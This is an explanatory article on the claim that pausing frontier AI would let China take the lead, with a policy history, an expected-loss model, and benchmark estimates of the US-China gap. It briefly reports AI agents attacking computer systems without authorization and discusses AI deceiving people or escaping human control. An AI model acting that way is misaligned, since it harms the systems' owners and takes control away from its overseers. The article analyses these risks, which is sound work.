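# The argument that pausing AI would hand the lead to China

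## What is the argument that pausing AI would hand the lead to China?

The argument that pausing AI would hand the lead to China is a national-security objection to stopping or slowing the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Its proponents say China would keep working while the United States and other democracies paused. They expect that Chinese developers would catch up with the Americans and then pass them, giving China the first AI systems powerful enough to decide the balance of power between countries. American executives and politicians have raised the objection since at least 2023. It became central to American AI politics in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down.

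Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies train and run their models on compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI, so that progress can speed up. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a very capable system, the result could be a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The lead is how many months earlier the United States reached the capability that China has now.

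A pause is a full stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, while pacing is deliberately developing it more slowly than possible. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the example of a cap on the compute that companies use for research, while they go on deploying AI as before. A pause is unilateral if one country or only the democracies stop while rivals remain free to continue. In a verified mutual pause, the United States and China both stop, and each can check that the other has.

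The China objection is strongest against a unilateral pause. Suppose the United States leads by six months and both countries would otherwise advance at the same steady speed. China would catch up in six months if the United States stopped completely, or in a year if the United States continued at half speed.

### The argument at full strength

The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence, or something close to it, might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In a statement that Anthropic published about the 2025 Paris AI summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the AI systems he expected within a few years to a new state full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The first task he drew from this comparison was to keep democracies ahead, so that authoritarian countries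 could not use AI to establish global military dominance.

The next premise is that America has no monopoly on AI development. An American law, or an agreement among American companies, does not bind a company in Beijing or Hangzhou. If Chinese developers can continue without American help, and the pause lasts longer than America's lead, they will overtake American developers.

So far the argument is only about power, so someone who fears loss of control more than Chinese dominance could accept every step and still want to pause. The full-strength version includes a reply to that person, which is that a pause in America does not prevent a misaligned superintelligence if a Chinese developer builds one anyway. Amodei (2026) made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in a passage quoted by Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*. He wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist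 Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they escaped those risks, they would still be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On this reasoning, a unilateral pause fails whether China loses control of the system and everyone suffers, or keeps control and dominates.

The reasoning depends on several things that Amodei's passage leaves open, such as how an advantage in AI models turns into military power. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, calls the reasoning "an incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. He still accepts its practical conclusion that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

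### Why it concerns AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement would make a pause more dangerous for the United States. If AI advanced at a steady rate, a six-month pause would work as it does in most industries, where a company that stops falls six months behind and can resume from there. The country might lose some markets and spend a while in second place. But once AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, progress may speed up sharply, and each month of lead would then represent much more capability. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The danger of pausing would grow in the same proportion. A rival six months behind at the old pace that began to move ten times as fast would catch up with a paused leader in less than three weeks.

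These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how far the process would go, but this possibility is why people press the objection hardest against a halt near the point where AI begins to improve itself. Many of them also think that point is close. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He treats this as the first reason to slow down, since the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. An opponent of slowing down can draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation, because a lead is worth most during this period, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

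### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

The idea of AI as a contest with China is older than the debate about pausing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to 2021 and 2022, when a general concern in American policy about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern about China. Policymakers feared that China might be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across all intellectual work. Washington therefore aimed to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down. The effort to slow China began in October 2022 with sweeping export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. A pause in the United States would work against the aim of helping American companies pursue AGI.

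The first prominent proposal for such a pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories, but no frontier company stopped. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, soon objected that the pause would simply benefit China. The investor Bill Ackman wrote that it would give America's enemies six more months to catch up, and compared it to delaying the Manhattan Project while Nazi Germany worked on a bomb. Both men assumed that only Americans would pause, although the letter had asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors.

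Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in much more detail in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, in which millions of automated researchers might make a decade of progress in a year or less. He believed the country that came out ahead would have a decisive military advantage, so he urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and expected the government to take charge of the effort. He also thought a comfortable lead would help with safety, because the United States could give up part of it at the critical moment to spend extra months on alignment, which it could not do if it were only weeks ahead.

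Frontier companies adopted the same premise. In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 and wrote that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. It said America's task was largely to avoid squandering the advantage it already had, especially in compute.

Four months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown. The immediate trigger was a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without authorization. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might grow beyond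 human control. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came out on 12 September. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google joined him the same day in backing a coordinated slowdown.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei distinguishes his proposal, which he calls pacing, from a pause. Model training and technical progress would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard their models and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people in any significant way or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about how stronger systems might fail. He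 considers the models of 2026 an almost endless source of such lessons.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult and need government support.
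3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In Bauschard's summary, Amodei argues that in the second step the democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, treats the lead as available time, so anything that lengthens it allows more caution at home. This explains why he combined a call for restraint with demands for tougher treatment of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, recounts that Amodei urged Washington to strengthen its controls on chip exports and to act against distillation, the training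 of one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. Amodei also told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow.

Amodei writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. But Parrack puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. If that is right, the democracies cannot gain a whole year by slowing down on their own without exceeding Amodei's limit. They would need a longer lead first, or Chinese developers would have to slow down too, which makes the third step much more important than its place at the end of the list suggests.

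In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first is about China, so a reader who rejected the China argument would still have to answer the other two. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also thinks the current period is the most dangerous in AI's development and wants developers to slow down enough to get through it safely.

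For that purpose, Amodei outlines American legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and pace frontier development more generally. The speed limits would apply where the China objection is strongest. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills to that end. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate, agrees with him on this point.

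### Who uses the argument, and against what

President Donald Trump uses this argument against slowing down in general. When asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails without naming any, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. That claim is the weak point in his version, because a country gains little by winning with a system it cannot control.

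In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". According to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), Trump has issued similar warnings, largely to people who want to restrict the building of data centres, an issue that is as much about electricity bills and water as about superintelligence. Bessent has also used the rivalry to argue for more open-source AI, telling Congress that America needed it to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). However, he does not rule out talking to Beijing, and *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the administration is open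 to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials.

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, the commentator Elliot Leavy (2026) applies the argument to pacing. He sees two ways for a country to win the race. It can reach superintelligence first, or it can supply the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and modify, on which everyone else builds. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model are incompatible with giving the model away. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models and cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese model. His argument concerns market share and influence in developing countries. It could be correct even if superintelligence were decades off, and it has no direct bearing on who would build superintelligence first.

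House Speaker Mike Johnson objects to a government-imposed moratorium on AI development but accepts a slowdown that companies choose. He told reporters on 15 September that there could be no moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", then said that the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). These positions are in tension, because a month of American delay gives Chinese developers an extra month whether Congress or a company's board decided on it. Johnson could reply that companies can drop a voluntary slowdown in a day if China surges, while a law takes longer to repeal.

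David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, also told the companies to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his reasons concern competition law and liability. Sacks rejected an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let the companies form a cartel, and a government approval process that would override product liability. He wrote that if the companies did not want superintelligence, the simplest course was for them to agree not to build it. His case against Amodei's requests does not depend on competition with China.

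Anthropic responds to demands of this kind by applying the China argument to companies. If a cautious company stops alone, a less cautious one takes its place, just as would happen with countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic instead wants companies to coordinate with government help, and Coxon proposes that countries coordinate too. He told American television that he hoped for "mutual slowing" with China, and that without it the United States risked an equally dangerous race, according to Superville and Tang.

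The remaining writers take the Chinese threat seriously but use it to argue only against a full or unilateral stop. They include Amodei and Bauschard, who wants the United States to keep enough capability to deter aggression but doubts that it needs an overwhelming lead. Parrack goes furthest in favour of slowing down. He weighs the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of losing the lead and concludes that the United States has room to slow down. These writers disagree with Trump and Leavy about what a lead is for. They would give up some of it for safety, so it matters a great deal to them how large the lead is and how quickly a slowdown would shrink it. Those figures matter less to someone who opposes any slowdown, but that person has to show that losing even a little of the lead would be worse than the accidents that extra time might prevent.

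## What has to be true for the argument to hold?

The argument rests on six premises. In its usual form it needs all of them, so an opponent has only to defeat one:

1. China is close enough behind to overtake the United States during a pause.
2. China would keep developing frontier AI while the United States stopped.
3. Chinese developers could reach superintelligence without American help, such as new American models to copy.
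4. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a large and lasting advantage.
5. A Chinese success would be worse than the danger that the pause removes.
6. The United States and China cannot agree on a pause that both would keep.

Some of these are ordinary empirical claims. Researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones and study how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Claims about how Chinese leaders would respond to an American pause, including whether they would join it, are harder to test because those leaders have not yet faced the choice and their answer may depend on how Washington behaves. The claim that the first superintelligence would bring a lasting advantage is also empirical, but it is a forecast about a technology that does not exist.

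Only the comparison between a Chinese success and the danger of going fast involves a value judgement. Evidence bears on parts of it, such as how likely a loss of control is and how the Chinese government would use its power. But people who agreed about every fact could still disagree about the pause, because no measurement can settle how much risk of losing control of AI a person should accept to avoid Chinese dominance.

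The case for racing ahead also has unstated premises. Mateusz, who examined it for the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies four: some AI system could in principle give a superpower dominance over the world; it would be good if the United States got there first; the United States can build such a system soon enough to justify the investment; and trying to build it remains the best option even after rivals react. The objection to a pause requires less, because someone can doubt that American dominance would be good, or even possible, and still want to keep China from getting ahead.

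The argument assumes that no mutual pause is available, which many advocates of a pause would reject. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss stopping AI entirely want both countries to stop. Pause AI, which the blog calls the most extreme organisation of this kind, asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign. The argument works against these advocates only if such a treaty is unattainable or if China could cheat on it undetected.

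### An expected-loss comparison

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how the premises depend on each other. Humans losing control of AI counts as a loss of 1, and a superintelligence that the United States keeps under control counts as a loss of 0. If the United States races, it is assumed to finish first and to run a risk r0 of losing control, so the expected loss from racing is r0.

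If the United States pauses, China finishes first with probability q. The Chinese project loses control with probability rc. If it succeeds instead, the loss is d, a fraction of the loss from losing control, which stands for how bad a world under Chinese dominance would be. With probability 1 − q the United States still finishes first, but at a lower risk r1, because it has used the extra time to make its systems safer. The expected loss from pausing is:

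q × (rc + (1 − rc)d) + (1 − q) × r1

The pause is better when this is smaller than r0, which happens when:

q < (r0 − r1) / (rc + (1 − rc)d − r1)

The top of the fraction is the safety that the United States gains by taking its time. The bottom is how much worse it is for China to finish first than for a careful United States to do so. Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk of losing control (r0 = 0.2), a pause halves it (r1 = 0.1), and a Chinese project would run a 30% risk (rc = 0.3). The answer then depends on d:

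| Loss if China succeeds (d) | The pause is better if China's chance of finishing first (q) is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.11 |

Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be half as bad as losing control of AI should therefore reject the pause if it gives China more than about an 18% chance of finishing first. Someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad can accept a chance of up to 37%. Even someone who does not care which government controls superintelligence (d = 0) should reject the pause if China's chance is above 50%, because the example assumes that the Chinese project is more dangerous than a racing American one. If the two were equally risky, that person would favour the pause however likely China was to finish first.

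The result also depends on how well developers use the time. If the pause cut the American risk only from 20% to 15%, the threshold at d = 0.5 would fall from 18% to 10%. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is about the size of this cut.

The comparison assumes that the United States is certain to finish first if it races. If China had a 10% chance of winning anyway, the threshold at d = 0.5 would rise to about 26%, since only the chance that the pause adds should count against it. The comparison also treats q and r1 as fixed, although both depend on the length of the pause. A week would hardly change either, while several years might make American systems much safer but also give China ample time to overtake the United States. The comparison leaves out the harm from delaying the benefits of AI and the damage that a controlled American superintelligence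 might do. Mateusz warns that it could concentrate power in a small ruling group and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The comparison also omits the risk that a race could provoke a war before anyone finishes.

Perhaps the largest simplification is that the calculation stops when one country finishes, so it leaves out the other country's project and that project's own risk of losing control. That omission would be reasonable only if finishing first were decisive.

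### How large an advantage would be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang on two ways superintelligence might provide one. It might find cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's ability to command its forces, or it might keep improving itself until its owner had a scientific lead nobody could close.

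This condition is very hard to meet. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use Stone Age technology. They have violently repelled attempts to make contact, and no modern state has brought them under its control by means it considers morally acceptable. Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there, which makes the example weaker, but it still shows that a huge technological advantage does not automatically bring political control. China and the United States are also much closer in power than any of these pairs.

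These examples are about whether America could dominate China, but if a large lead would not let Washington dictate to Beijing, it might not let Beijing dictate to Washington either. Nuclear weapons are a further reason for doubt. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, because many of the systems that control the weapons are not networked and cyberattacks cannot easily disrupt them.

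Turning a better AI model into military power also takes many steps. Bauschard writes that a country needs minerals, components, energy, factories, trained engineers and military units that can use the result before it can field AI-driven drones. China could match or exceed the United States in several of these even with worse models. He suggests judging a lead by whether it defeats the other side's countermeasures, works at scale outside tests, and lasts beyond the next model release. A lead on a general ranking of models shows none of these. If China could disable American weapons and the United States had no defence, China would have a serious advantage even if the ability came from a model that ranked second.

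People who believe in decisive advantage can reply that these examples involve human armies and human inventions, whereas superintelligence might design new weapons, and the factories to make them, much faster than people could. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much capability a country could gain before its rival caught up.

### How months could become a large gap

Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and AI's contribution to research doubles the speed of progress every six months. The leader makes one unit of progress in the first half-year, then two, four and eight in the next three. The lead stays at six months, but the gap in capability doubles every half-year, because it equals the leader's progress over the latest half-year.

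In November 2026, OpenAI published data that bear on whether progress is speeding up in this way. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later techniques mainly harness it.

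*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer six months behind would lack an improvement that used to take about three and a half years.

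The sevenfold change does not mean that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That omission makes the earlier period look slower than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, though they are nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Part of the sevenfold change therefore comes from renewed progress in pretraining, which had stalled.

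There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the bend.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. METR's graph bends at about the time of the first model to benefit, in March 2026. If gw is right, the acceleration may not have been caused by AI, and it may not last once OpenAI has finished applying that research.

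METR has more direct evidence from another company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with unusual access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

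AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. This matters for China because a rival with good AI researchers but few chips could not reproduce the full acceleration.

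Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks even a doubling of the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute does not speed up, labour must increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, which is four to nine times. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is now about tenfold. If the speedup compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

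Such an extrapolation could fail in many ways. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) examines one of them, the possibility that some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large training runs. Better algorithms would then yield less progress than past results suggest, unless compute grew too. Davidson expects this effect to be small because of how companies probably measure their progress, but wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

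Under METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a six-month lead would be worth a year of progress at the old pace. That is a substantial advantage, but hardly enough to dominate another nuclear power. The case for a decisive advantage depends on further acceleration that nobody has yet observed.

### Does the race have a finish line?

Even rapid self-improvement does not by itself make a lead permanent. In the example of two countries six months apart, the follower still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, so if progress stops, the follower catches up six months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those six months to stop the follower from catching up, or use its better AI to lengthen the lead.

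Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing for the national-security site Lawfare, argue that "race" is the wrong word because new weapons have historically given their inventors only a temporary edge before spreading to every country able to build them. In their view, the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They argue that if American policymakers have that in mind, they should say so openly.

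AI may spread faster than earlier military technology. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Theft could spread AI even faster. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copy secret algorithms.

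Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions. Countries have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody can download. AI knowledge spreads through published papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But making the chips that run AI also takes factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills, so a country could have the right algorithms and still be unable to use them on the same scale as its rival.

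Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to run into limits on hardware and electricity, which would let a competitor catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. But they accept that the advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They respond mainly that building it before anyone can reliably align it would be reckless. This is a strong reason for both countries to slow down, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China refuses.

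The history of the atomic bomb supports either side, depending on the period. Wang is sceptical of decisive advantage partly because the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb. Sam Roggeveen replies in the Lowy Institute's article that the Second World War would surely have ended differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. During the Cold War it mattered less who had come second or third. On this view, the value of being first depends on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival when the weapon arrives. The United States and China are not at war, so the Cold War is the closer comparison for now.

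Falling behind can be dangerous even in a race with no finish line. In *AI Race*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite from indefinite races. A definite race has a clear end and a permanent winner, and who leads along the way does not matter. An indefinite race has no end, and a competitor can reverse a loss, but each side's position matters at every moment because a rival may exploit a temporary weakness. Their example is the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither could gain a permanent edge, but Germany feared a British attack whenever its own navy was weaker.

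Prasad and Welch think AI is an indefinite race, and they reach the opposite conclusion from Arbel and Tokson. If China moved ahead even briefly and did not expect to stay there, its leaders might decide to attack Taiwan while they could. A pause could create that opportunity even if the United States later regained the lead. But an American sprint could also tempt China to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

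The expected-loss comparison also depends on whether the race has an end. Suppose that both countries eventually build superintelligence, regardless of who is first, and that each project carries a separate risk of losing control. With the earlier numbers, there is a 44% chance that at least one project escapes control if the United States races, and a 37% chance if it pauses. The Chinese project is dangerous in both cases, so its risk no longer counts against the pause. At d = 0.5 the threshold rises only from 18% to 22%, but at d = 0.1 the pause is better however likely China is to finish first. And d should be closer to 0.1 if the United States can recover from second place, unless China starts a war while it is ahead.

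## How far behind American AI models are Chinese ones?

Researchers usually measure the American lead as the time between the release of the best Chinese model and that of the first American model that performed as well. If a Chinese model released in July performs like an American model from March, China is four months behind.

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) describes ways to measure the lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A researcher can date the match from the weaker American model, which gives a longer lag than dating it from the stronger one. A researcher can also fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, which smooths over individual releases. Without smoothing, the lag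 grows each day until a better Chinese model arrives and then drops, so two careful estimates made a month apart can differ a lot.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. It is hard to compare models over several years on a single benchmark, because early models fail almost everything on a hard test and later ones get nearly full marks on an easy test. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

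expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, so a model does not need a score on every benchmark. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

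By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago an American model first beat it by more than one point. The lag has ranged from four months to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

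Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by a smaller margin since January, an average of four months, or 8 points. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed, so this is a rough proxy for the gap between the countries.

However, the estimates of four months and 8 points seem inconsistent. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes 8/14 of a year, or nearly seven months.

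Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random sample of the results. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up, even if it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or about six to nine months at the trend pace. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the lag, though it might have been four months if noise hid some of the open models' ability.

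Epoch AI used different rules for the seven-month and four-month figures, so the drop between them is also not evidence that China was catching up. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag of open-weight models at three months, or 7 points, so by that comparison they had fallen slightly further behind.

For a more direct check, the table below uses Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. It lists four models that set a new Chinese record in 2026, each with the American record-holders that scored just below and just above it. The shorter lag is measured from the stronger American model and the longer lag from the weaker one.

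| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Score | American models just below and above | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | o3-pro (147.5), GPT-5 (150.0) | 5.7 to 7.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro (150.3), Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 5.0 to 6.4 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 5.2 to 6.0 months |
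| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Chinese models' lag at release shrank somewhat over these six months, but it grew again between releases. By 1 September, no Chinese model had passed Kimi K3, which was then six to seven months behind.

### DeepSeek's model on public and private tests

The US government estimated a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a simpler version of item response theory, in which benchmark tasks differ only in difficulty, and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

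DeepSeek's own results, by contrast, suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that the gap depended on the test. On published problems from a high-school mathematics competition, V4 scored 96%, the same as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model. But on a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Opus 4.6. On abstract reasoning puzzles that were also private, V4 scored 46%, against 79% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for Opus 4.6. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

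A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by about four to six months on the nine public ones and about eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Epoch suggests, plausibly, that this is because developers of open models train harder towards public tests. If so, public benchmarks overstate how well these models would handle unfamiliar work, and an index made mostly of public benchmarks understates the American lead.

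The estimated gap also depends on which Chinese model is measured. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. That is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek. But Moonshot, another Chinese company, had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and K2.6 scored almost two points higher on Epoch's index. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but a model it had not evaluated could be better. The choice of model may therefore explain some of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's shorter figures.

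### The dispute over Kimi K3

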